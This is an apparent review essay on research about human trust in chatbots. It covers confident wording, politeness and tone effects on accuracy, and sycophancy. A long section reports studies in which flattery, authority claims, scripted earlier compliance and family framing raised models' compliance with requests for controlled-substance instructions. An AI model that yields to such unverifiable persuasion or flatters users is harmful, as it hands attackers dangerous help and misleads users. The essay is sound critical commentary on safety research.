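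Models sometimes sound sure when they are wrong, so how confident they sound is not a reliable way to judge whether they are right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include phrases expressing how sure they were in their answers to about 7,500 questions in each of five languages. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, 15% of its answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The figures for two Llama 3.1 models were 39% and 49%.

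GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. But people who spoke both languages were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, so the extra hedging may not have protected Japanese users. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people rely even more on plain answers, which express neither doubt nor certainty, than on emphatic ones. Most answers are plain because models rarely express their confidence unless a prompt asks for it.

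People who speak the same language also disagree about what a hedge means. Terranova and colleagues asked speakers of seven languages what range of confidence various phrases expressed. The ranges were typically 22 to 29 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than English speakers did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. The study had only seven to ten people per language, so the differences between languages are uncertain, but a chatbot that translates its hedges word for word may not convey the same confidence in every language.

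### From hard tasks to easy ones

People who have seen a model answer one question well have to guess what else it can do. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Each time, a person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate.

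For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would. BERT predicted a change more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% vs. 32%).

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how a stronger model can do worse in practice. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. After a few tries, a user gives A only arithmetic problems, but decides that B is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds. A then gets every problem right, and B gets a third of its problems wrong.

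How much this matters depends on the cost of mistakes. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses α, using the model is worthwhile when the user's confidence is above:

α / (1 + α)

The threshold is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99% if it does 99 times as much harm.

The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers, giving wrong answers more weight when mistakes mattered more. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). They conclude that people can become overconfident in larger models after short interactions.

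But at the 99% threshold, the eight scores were almost the same, and the best was 0.392, for Alpaca, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The score there depends almost entirely on how sure people are of answers that turn out to be wrong, which was roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. GPT-4 would also give fewer wrong answers to the same questions. Both percentages are BERT estimates based on people's guesses about an unnamed model. So the mathematical example shows that a stronger model can do worse, but the data are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

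There is other evidence that people over-generalize. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports that people infer a lot from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks they find hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing that they aren't. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that professionals may make a similar mistake when they expect a model's gains on benchmarks to carry over to untested tasks.

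An experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, suggests the opposite. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so perhaps the simple ones didn't seem much easier than the complex ones. But failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them more than failures on complex ones did.

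Models have become much more reliable on easy tasks, but they still fail some of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, while people working alone were right 91% of the time on a sample of the same prompts.

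The prompts came in groups of four similar prompts. When the researchers required a model to get all four right on four attempts each, the top five models averaged only 86%. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 attempts right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The failures were therefore concentrated in particular prompts. Across all models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Users could learn to double-check a model when it counts things in pictures, but they wouldn't guess from its skill at mathematics that they need to. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so failure rates on everyday easy tasks are probably lower.

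### Does a polite chatbot make people less careful?

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people were more likely to notice an AI's mistakes when it was polite.

In one study, 196 students took a quiz of 30 difficult questions. A simulated chatbot helped 120 of them, but gave false answers to nine of the questions. Its answers included polite phrases such as "with respect" for 52 students and had a neutral tone for the other 68. Students with the polite chatbot got 69% of the quiz right, compared with 68% for those with the neutral chatbot and 39% for those without any AI.

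Pak and colleagues report that students chose the chatbot's false answer 25% of the time when its tone was neutral and 20% when it was polite. They accepted its correct answers about equally often in both tones (64% and 62%).

These figures are probably shares of all 30 questions. If students had accepted 62% of the polite chatbot's 21 correct answers and 20% of its nine false ones, they could have got at most 67% of the quiz right, but they got 69%. If the figures are shares of all the questions, students accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's false answers and 67% of the polite one's. Both the effect of politeness and students' willingness to believe false answers would then be larger than they first appear.

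Students didn't trust the polite chatbot significantly more or less, but they found the quiz more mentally demanding with it. The researchers suggest that the students paid closer attention to its answers, perhaps partly because a polite chatbot was unusual.

The wording itself may also have made them suspicious. One false answer named an invented Italian immigrant as the designer of Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The polite version ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which could easily make a reader doubt the story. Many of the chatbot's polite phrases would sound odd from a person too. A fairer test would use natural courtesies, such as "Happy to help", and keep every factual sentence the same.

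## Do polite or rude prompts change the quality of answers?

People often help more willingly when asked nicely, so some users hope that courtesy will get them better answers from a chatbot. A 2024 Scientific American article said that it might. Nathan Bos, a researcher quoted in the article, suggested that polite wording may lead a model to draw on more courteous, and probably more credible, parts of the internet. Later experiments produced conflicting results about which tone works best, and most of the differences were small.

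### Early evidence that insults hurt

The magazine's advice came from *Should We Respect LLMs?*, in which Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers ranked the prompts to check the levels. The researchers then gave several models thousands of multiple-choice exam questions in each language. These are some of the English results:

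| Politeness of the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 (most polite) | 60.0% | 75.8% | 55.1% |
| Level 4 | 57.9% | 79.1% | 51.7% |
| Level 2 | 57.1% | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| Level 1 (rudest) | 51.9% | 76.5% | 28.4% |

The rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag, lowered GPT-3.5's score by several points and roughly halved Llama 2's. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, scored about the same with the rudest and the most polite prompts.

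With the rudest prompt, Llama 2 scored 28.4%, barely better than guessing among four options. The version without post-training scored 51.2% with the rudest prompt, so most of the drop seems to come from post-training. Part of the drop may reflect refusals rather than worse reasoning. The post-trained model often refused to answer very rude prompts in another of the study's tasks, and a refusal on an exam question would count as a wrong answer.

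GPT-3.5 did worst with the rudest prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese, but the best level of politeness varied by language. It did best with the most polite prompts in English and with the second-rudest in Japanese. In Chinese, it did second worst with the most polite prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because Chinese exam questions don't usually contain polite requests.

### The opposite result, from 50 questions

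Dobariya and Kumar (*Mind Your Tone*, October 2025) reported that GPT-4o gave better answers to rude prompts. They wrote five versions of each of 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history by adding different openings. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

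| Tone | Questions right out of 50, average of ten runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Very rude | 42.4 | 84.8% |
| Rude | 41.4 | 82.8% |
| Neutral | 41.1 | 82.2% |
| Polite | 40.7 | 81.4% |
| Very polite | 40.4 | 80.8% |

On a 50-question test, the four-percentage-point gap between very polite and very rude prompts amounts to only two questions.

The researchers ran each version ten times, and the gap was highly statistically significant. But every run used the same 50 questions, so the repeated runs can show that the gap on those questions isn't due to random variation in the model's answers, not whether it would appear on other questions.

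Suppose tone has no general effect, but any change in wording alters the answers to a few borderline questions, and each change is equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong. If two answers change, there is a one in two chance that both change in the same direction, which produces a four-point gap. If four answers change, the chance of a gap of at least four points is five in eight. A result like this could therefore easily occur even if rudeness didn't help in general.

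The size of this random error depends on the number of questions:

error in the gap ≈ √(share of answers that change / number of questions)

If a change in tone switches 8% of answers between right and wrong, the difference in accuracy on a 50-question test has a standard error of about four percentage points. Researchers would need nearly 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference.

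The openings also differed in more than tone. One rude opening told the model to "try to focus", which is an instruction as well as an insult. The neutral version had no opening, so any difference between it and the other versions could come from their extra sentence, whatever its tone.

In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar ran the same 50 questions on GPT-4o again. Their second paper called *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports 82.2% accuracy for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones. The gap had shrunk from 4 percentage points to 0.4, and neutral prompts now did worst.

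### Larger tests

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of openings with 1,446 exam questions in six subjects. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and calculated the uncertainty across questions rather than runs.

Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, better in five and equally well in four. This is weaker evidence than 36 independent comparisons would be, because each very rude score counts twice and all three models answered the same questions.

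Only three of the 36 differences were statistically significant, and about two would be by chance if tone had no effect. All three were in philosophy or law, and the largest was 3.2 points. When the researchers combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, scores with very rude prompts ranged from 0.5 points better to 1.9 points worse. Rudeness may therefore make these models' answers slightly worse, but there is no sign that it improves them.

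In their 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar also tested four models on 570 exam questions and added flattery and threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Accuracy fell from 82.4% with neutral prompts to 71.2% with threats for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and from 70.9% to 60.5% with flattery for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threats than with any other tone.

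These large effects almost disappeared in a later experiment. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, again used seven tones and 570 questions, but told the models to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the range from the worst tone to the best:

| Model | No step-by-step reasoning requested | Step-by-step reasoning requested |
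|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3–81.3% | 87.8–89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2–82.4% | 86.2–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4–90.7% | 87.7–90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5–73.0% | 85.3–88.3% |

Writing out the reasoning may make a model less sensitive to an irrelevant opening. But the second experiment also used different openings and settings, so the request for reasoning may not be the only cause.

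Chance could explain much of the remaining difference in the right-hand column. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 25 questions right with the neutral prompt but wrong with the rude one. Its overall scores imply that about eight others changed from wrong to right, so roughly 6% of answers changed. If each new wording changed that many answers at random, the best and worst scores among seven equally good tones would typically differ by about two points.

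### Please, orders and single questions

A prompt's tone can greatly affect how well a model answers a particular question, even if it has little effect on average. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very difficult science questions. They asked each question 100 times with each of two openings, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

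Researchers counted how many questions each model got right most of the time. GPT-4o scored 4 points higher when ordered to answer, which chance could explain. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please", which is harder to attribute to chance. But when the researchers counted only questions a model got right at least 90 times out of 100, neither model showed a clear difference.

On individual questions, the opening could make a large difference. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one opening than with the other. On another question, the other opening did better by 63 points. With 100 attempts per opening, the random error is only about seven points, so the wording clearly affected GPT-4o's answers to these questions.

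However, nobody knows how to predict which opening will suit which question, and the effects largely cancelled out across all 198 questions. In a set of 50, a few questions whose answers depend on the opening could produce a gap like the one in the first *Mind Your Tone* paper.

Telling the model how to format its answer mattered more than being polite. It increased the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini.

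### A score that leaves out accuracy

*No Universal Courtesy*, from April 2026, covers the widest range of languages and conversations of these studies. It includes 22,500 prompt-response pairs from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. The researchers varied how polite the prompt and the conversation before it were.

Software scored each response from 0 to 1 on eight qualities: coherence, clarity, depth, responsiveness to the prompt, connection to the earlier conversation, lack of toxic language, conciseness and readability. The overall score is their average:

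quality = sum of the eight scores / 8

None of the eight assesses whether the response is true, so a fluent, well-organized falsehood could score higher than a clumsy but correct answer.

According to the abstract, polite prompts improve quality by up to 11%, but that figure seems to reflect the tone of the earlier conversation rather than the tone of the prompt. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a relative difference of 10.6%. Across all five models, the difference was only 0.03 points.

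Even this may partly come from the scoring, because one of the eight scores depends on how closely a response resembles the user's earlier messages. A civil response to a user who has been insulting the model could lose points for not resembling the insults.

The politeness of the prompt itself made no significant difference in English or Hindi. In Spanish, blunt and challenging prompts scored 0.068 points higher than friendly ones. The researchers attribute this to Spanish speakers' greater acceptance of directness, but they didn't test that explanation.

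### Tips and emotional language

Some users promise a chatbot a tip. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested such promises on 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a grid. Neither offering money for each correct answer nor telling the models to behave like human participants had a detectable effect.

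The models already added numbers perfectly, so a tip couldn't have raised their addition scores. But they averaged only 27% on counting zeros and 25% on small Sudoku puzzles, so they had plenty of room to improve on those. These were harmless tasks, so the result doesn't show whether offers or pressure can get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse.

Adding an emotional sentence before a question also does little on average. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports mostly small effects, with more variation on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could improve one model's answers and worsen another's.

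Rewriting the whole question in emotional language seems to do more harm. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a student who rants about a teacher while asking what exam mark they need to pass. The researchers rewrote 900 problems, most of them mathematical, to express each of six emotions without changing the numbers or relationships.

Across 18 models, the emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points. Unemotional paraphrases did not, and rewriting the emotional versions in neutral language recovered most of the lost accuracy. Emotion may not be the only cause, because a rant also contains remarks irrelevant to the problem. A user in a hurry is more likely to write like this than to begin with a formal insult.

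### Length and style

Tone may affect the length of an answer more than its accuracy. In Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, each model's accuracy varied by about 1 to 3 points across tones. But its average answer was 13% to 44% shorter with the tone that produced the shortest answers than with the tone that produced the longest.

However, the prompts also asked for different things. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", while the polite one asked it to read the question carefully. GPT-4o's answers averaged 223 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the rude prompt and 277 after the polite one. A polite request for a short answer might have worked just as well.

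Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, isolated politeness better. They took 15,961 real messages to ChatGPT and had GPT-4 Turbo make the polite ones less polite and the rest polite, changing as little else as possible. Typically, it added or removed "could you please".

GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the polite versions were about 14 word fragments (3%) shorter than its answers to the other versions. When 401 people rated the quality of a sample of the answers, those to polite prompts averaged 5.26 out of 7 and those to the other prompts averaged 5.37, a difference that chance could explain. The sample came from only 20 pairs of prompts, so the ratings are weak evidence about the rest of the answers.

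The polite versions were only two word fragments longer on average. Delavande and colleagues found that writing a fragment takes far more energy than reading one, so politeness would have saved a little energy here.

But polite prompts sometimes lead to longer answers. In Yin and colleagues' English tests, models generally wrote longer summaries when the prompt was more polite, though the summaries' measured quality hardly changed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also wrote more when the prompt was extremely rude.

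Tone can also affect the style of a reply. *No Universal Courtesy* cites a study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. A user may find such an answer less pleasant even if it is just as accurate.

### What users can expect from current models

None of these politeness experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the effect of tone on quality has changed between generations of models, so a tone that helps with one model may not help with its successor. GPT-5-nano answered Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions correctly more than 99% of the time in every tone, but the test was so easy for it that tone had almost no room to affect the score.

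Saying "please" to current models probably doesn't affect accuracy much. Users are more likely to benefit from stating the problem clearly, leaving out unrelated complaints and letting the model reason before it answers. For an important question, they could also ask again in different words in a new conversation. If the answer changes, they should check it elsewhere, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

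Someone who wants a shorter answer can ask for one. When Alavi and colleagues asked the model to answer one question in fragments of 100 to 300 words, it missed the requested length by at most 18%.

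## Do human persuasion techniques make models give in?

Politeness and promised tips seem to have little effect on how well a model answers ordinary questions, but wording might matter more for requests that models tend to refuse. After a refusal, a user may try what works on a reluctant person, such as praise, a deadline or the name of somebody important.

Human persuasion techniques can make a model more likely to comply. The size of the effect depends on the exact wording and the model. At least one technique that works on people makes several models less compliant.

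### Cialdini's seven principles

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, groups the ways people persuade each other into seven principles. He and other researchers tested all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in a preliminary study called *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). In half of the conversations, the user asked the model to call them a jerk, a harmless request that it often declined.

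For each principle, the researchers wrote two versions of the request. One used the principle. The other, the control, was similar in length, tone and context but left the principle out or weakened it. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Principle | How it works among people | What differed from the control | Insults, control | Insults, with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials | A famous AI developer, not a man who knew nothing about AI, had said the model would help | 32% | 72% |
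| Commitment | People try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to | The user first asked for a milder insult | 19% | 100% |
| Liking | People help those they like, and praise encourages liking | The user praised the model, not humans | 28% | 50% |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | The user had spent a lot of time helping the model, not a little | 12% | 23% |
| Scarcity | People want what is about to run out | The model had 60 seconds to help, not unlimited time | 13% | 85% |
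| Social proof | People do what others like them do | 92% of other models had agreed, not 8% | 90% | 96% |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | The user said the model was like family | 2% | 47% |

In the other half of the conversations, the user asked how to make a regulated drug. Across all 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from about 33% to 72%. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect shrank from 39 to 28 percentage points.

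Supposedly neutral changes in wording affected compliance more than most of the persuasion did. All seven controls asked for the same insult, but compliance ranged from 2% to 90%. The control for commitment was just the bare request, which succeeded 19% of the time. The control for social proof succeeded 90% of the time, even though it said that nearly all other models had refused. That prompt also mentioned a study and said the user was fine with the insult, and either remark may have mattered far more than the claim about other models.

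The researchers also ran a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, with 49 combinations of principle and request. In 12 of them, the model always complied with the control, so persuasion could not increase compliance. In another ten, it never complied with either version. In the remaining 27, the researchers report that compliance rose from 23% with the control to 33% with persuasion.

It makes sense to leave out the 12 combinations in which compliance couldn't rise. But in the other ten, persuasion could have worked and didn't. If these count as zeros, the average rise falls from 10.4 points to less than 8:

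27 × 10.4 / 37 ≈ 7.6

### The 2026 study

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published the main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which wrote out some reasoning before answering.

This time the researchers dropped the insult request and asked only for instructions for making one of six controlled substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000.

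Newer models often give part of an answer instead of refusing outright, so a language model scored each reply as no, partial or full compliance. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that people also scored 70 of the conversations. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.73 with the automatic ones, which is good but far from perfect. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a difference between the two versions rather than create one.

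Counting partial and full compliance together, the models complied with 35.3% of the control requests and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. These are the rates for each principle:

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
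| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Commitment accounts for a large part of the average. Without it, the mean difference falls from about 16 points to about 12:

(10 + 7 + 7 + 9 + 19 + 22) / 6 ≈ 12.3

The effect was fairly consistent across models. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of three models and seven principles, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

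The overall rates are weak evidence of how often these models help with dangerous requests in general, because the researchers first tested many substances and kept ones for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This was sensible for detecting an effect, since a rate already at 0% or 100% may not move. But persuasion might have much less effect on requests that models always refuse.

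### What the control prompts can and can't answer

Most of the controls were similar in length, tone and story to the prompts they were compared with, so the higher compliance probably came from the detail that differed. Some of the politeness experiments were less closely matched, because only the neutral prompt lacked an opening sentence.

But a matched control doesn't show whether a persuasive prompt works better than simply asking. The control for commitment was again the bare request, and the models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority (35%), reciprocity (31%) and liking (26%), and about as often as with the one for unity (45%). In the liking prompt, praise raised compliance compared with the same prompt without praise, but something else in both prompts seems to have lowered compliance by much more.

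The number of conversations also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The researchers wrote one pair of prompts for each principle and changed little except the substance. Like Dobariya and Kumar's repeated runs of the same 50 questions, these repetitions don't test other ways of flattering the model or appealing to authority.

If each pair of wordings were equally likely to raise or lower compliance by chance, all seven would raise it only once in 128 times. That would be fairly strong evidence for persuasion in general if the prompts had never been revised. However, two of the researchers told Dolan that simple versions of some tactics failed on newer models and that they had to find subtler ones. Finding a version that works shows that persuasion is possible, but a typical attempt might well fail.

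Meincke and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as a general ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect depended on how they worded the principle. The two studies support this warning. Scarcity raised compliance with the insult request by 72 points in 2025, more than any other principle except commitment, but by only 9 points in 2026, with a different prompt and a different request.

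### Did the prompts test what their names suggest?

Commitment was the most effective principle, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In that condition, the conversation already contained a similar but less objectionable request and the model's full answer to it. A person who had given that answer might feel bound to be consistent, but a language model continues text, so it may just be following the earlier example.

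Til Jordan, who tested a related technique, notes in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that the 2026 study scripted this earlier compliance. Jordan (2026) also cites research in which models became more compliant after examples of compliance in a conversation and less compliant after examples of refusal, as one would expect if models follow examples.

An earlier answer doesn't always make models more likely to comply, though. In Jordan's own experiment, models that had just answered a harmless factual question were less likely to fulfil a request for a critical opinion, by 18 points on average. So the effect seems to depend on how closely the first request resembles the second, which again could reflect either consistency or imitation. Researchers could separate the two by presenting the same earlier answer as another model's work. If compliance rose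 just as much, commitment would not explain the effect.

The prompts for authority and unity changed the situation as well as the social cue. In the unity condition, the request came from a relative instead of a stranger. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance from 6% to 66%. Cialdini would say that a shared identity encourages cooperation. But a stranger asking how to make a controlled substance is also more suspicious than a relative asking, so the model may have treated the relative's request as less likely to be dangerous. A useful third case would be a trusted colleague, who is neither a stranger nor family.

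A similar objection applies to authority, because an expert is more likely than a passer-by to have a legitimate reason for asking. The objection is weaker here, since people also defer to experts partly because experts tend to know what they are doing. Status also seemed to affect models in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026), which reports that lower-status AI agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests.

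Whatever the mechanism, the results are a problem for safety. The models gave more help because of a claim about who was asking, which they couldn't check and anyone could make up.

### What reasoning changed

A model that reasons in writing can detect a persuasion tactic before it answers, and the models in the 2026 study sometimes did. In the liking condition, one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect persuasion. They compared this to people, who may do the opposite of what they are told when they feel manipulated.

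The models still gave in more often with persuasion than without it, by an average of 16 points. The average rise in the preliminary study was about 39 points, so resistance seems to have increased.

Reasoning may not have caused this increase. The 2026 models were newer, came from three companies instead of one, and had different safety training. The researchers also switched reasoning on for all of them, so the study can't show how the same models would have behaved without it.

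Meincke and colleagues also attribute some of the difference to the insult, which they consider an easier request. Their 2025 data give little support to this, since persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 points for the drug. The choice of substances may have mattered more, since the 2026 substances came from official lists of controlled drugs and chemicals.

Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if models ever completely stopped giving in to human persuasion techniques.

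### Stronger and newer models

GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were among their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and those companies have since released much stronger ones. No published study seems to have tested all seven principles on the strongest models of late 2026, but two studies from that autumn tested related techniques on larger or newer models.

Jordan tested the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment with people, 50% agreed to the small request after refusing a large one, compared with 17% of those who got only the small request. Later research found a smaller but reliable effect.

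For the small request, Jordan asked models which institution of a certain kind deserved some negative judgement, in their opinion. The large request was to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan used 60 questions and ran each one ten times per condition in August 2026. These are the results for six of the nine models:

| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after refusing the large request |
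|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 12% |

Chance could explain the changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but not the others. The technique made Claude Opus 5 much more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less compliant, although both had answered about equally often when asked directly. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, because the largest OpenAI and Google models in the test were the ones that became less compliant.

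The table includes all three models from the 2026 Wharton study. In that study, each of the seven principles raised compliance in all three models, but here door-in-the-face did not clearly raise it in any of them. The requests were different, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But they show that the success of seven human techniques doesn't reliably predict whether an eighth will work.

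The backfiring doesn't seem to be due to models noticing the tactic. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a large request mentioned persuasion, though a model might notice a tactic without mentioning it. Jordan also tried the technique on requests that models had refused in public safety tests, most of them for something usable, such as instructions or code. It didn't significantly increase any model's compliance, and Claude Opus 5 became 13 points less compliant. The 60 opinion questions all followed one template, so the gains may not extend far beyond them.

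The second study, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), is about social proof. It had six models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, fill in the missing word in ten sentences. One sentence was about soup that looked plain but turned out to be surprisingly good or bad.

Each model first filled in each blank 100 times, which showed which words it preferred. The researchers then gave it a choice of words, with and without a report that other participants had all picked the one it chose less often. With ten other participants, that word's share of the answers rose by:

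- 49 points if the model had often used the word itself
- 30 points if it had never used the word, but the meaning was close to that of its favourite
- 24 points if the meaning was only partly similar
- 0 points if the meaning was very different

One other participant produced a rise of 22 points in the first case, and ten had about the same effect as five. For words the models often used themselves, the rise with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

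So newer models do follow a crowd, but only towards plausible answers. The task was also harmless and had several acceptable answers, so switching from one good word to another isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment didn't test whether a reported majority could also get these models to do something they would normally refuse.

### Are models "parahuman"?

Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman", which they define as "acting in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behavior". They suggest that a model trained on human text can behave as if it wanted to fit in or felt obliged to return a favour, but they don't claim that models have feelings.

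There is good evidence that human persuasion techniques can make models give in. Several cues that make people more compliant also made three models from different companies more compliant, at least in the wordings tested. The comparison with people is indirect, however, because the researchers didn't give the same prompts to human participants. They also note that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments. One model's compliance rose from 19% to 100% after one small request, a change in the same direction as in people but much larger.

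The claim about motivation is harder to support, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Bose (2026) illustrates this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch's participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several people give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

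Bose gave three openly available models a text version of Asch's conformity experiment. None of them followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt said it was a replication of Asch's experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. The two Llama models still almost never conformed.

gpt-oss-120B seems more likely to have reached 83% by doing what the experiment's name suggested than by giving in to social pressure. With unfamiliar symbols in place of lines, the rate fell to 39%, so familiarity with the original may have contributed. The Wharton prompts didn't name any experiment, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them, but it shows why a humanlike result isn't enough to establish a humanlike cause.

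Bose's results also fit Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's. In both studies, models ignored a crowd that gave a clearly unsuitable answer, unless the prompt announced the experiment. Asch's experiment became famous for showing people's willingness to deny what they can plainly see, which doesn't seem to carry over to models.

Two of the Wharton researchers also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, but not if a survey of AIs does. They see this as a sign of humanlike behaviour. But people are most influenced by others who are similar to them, so if social proof worked the same way in models, a survey of AIs should have more effect than a survey of people. A simpler explanation is that the model's training text contains many examples of people following other people's advice and very few of people following advice from AIs.

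The finding may not hold for every model either. In the 2025 study, the social proof prompts described what other language models had done, and they still raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by 5 percentage points for the insult request and 17 for the drug request.

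## Warmth and agreement: what they do to answers and to users

Some users flatter chatbots, hoping to get more out of them. Chatbots also flatter, reassure and agree with their users. In experiments, models trained to sound warmer gave more wrong answers, and people who got agreeable advice about a quarrel became more convinced that they were in the right. Researchers still disagree about how much of the lost accuracy comes from the warmth itself.

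### Kind friends and agreeable advisers

People often soften bad news for someone they like. They tell white lies about haircuts and bad poems, and they find it harder to be blunt with a friend who is struggling. This makes what they say a little less accurate, but protecting the friendship is often worth it.

People also tend to think well of advisers who agree with them. That can be reasonable, because two people who reach the same conclusion separately are more likely to be right than one. But agreement is informative only if the adviser would have disagreed with someone who was wrong. Suppose you quarrel with your sister and think it equally likely that you were right or wrong. If an adviser then tells you that you were right:

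chance that you were right = r / (r + w)

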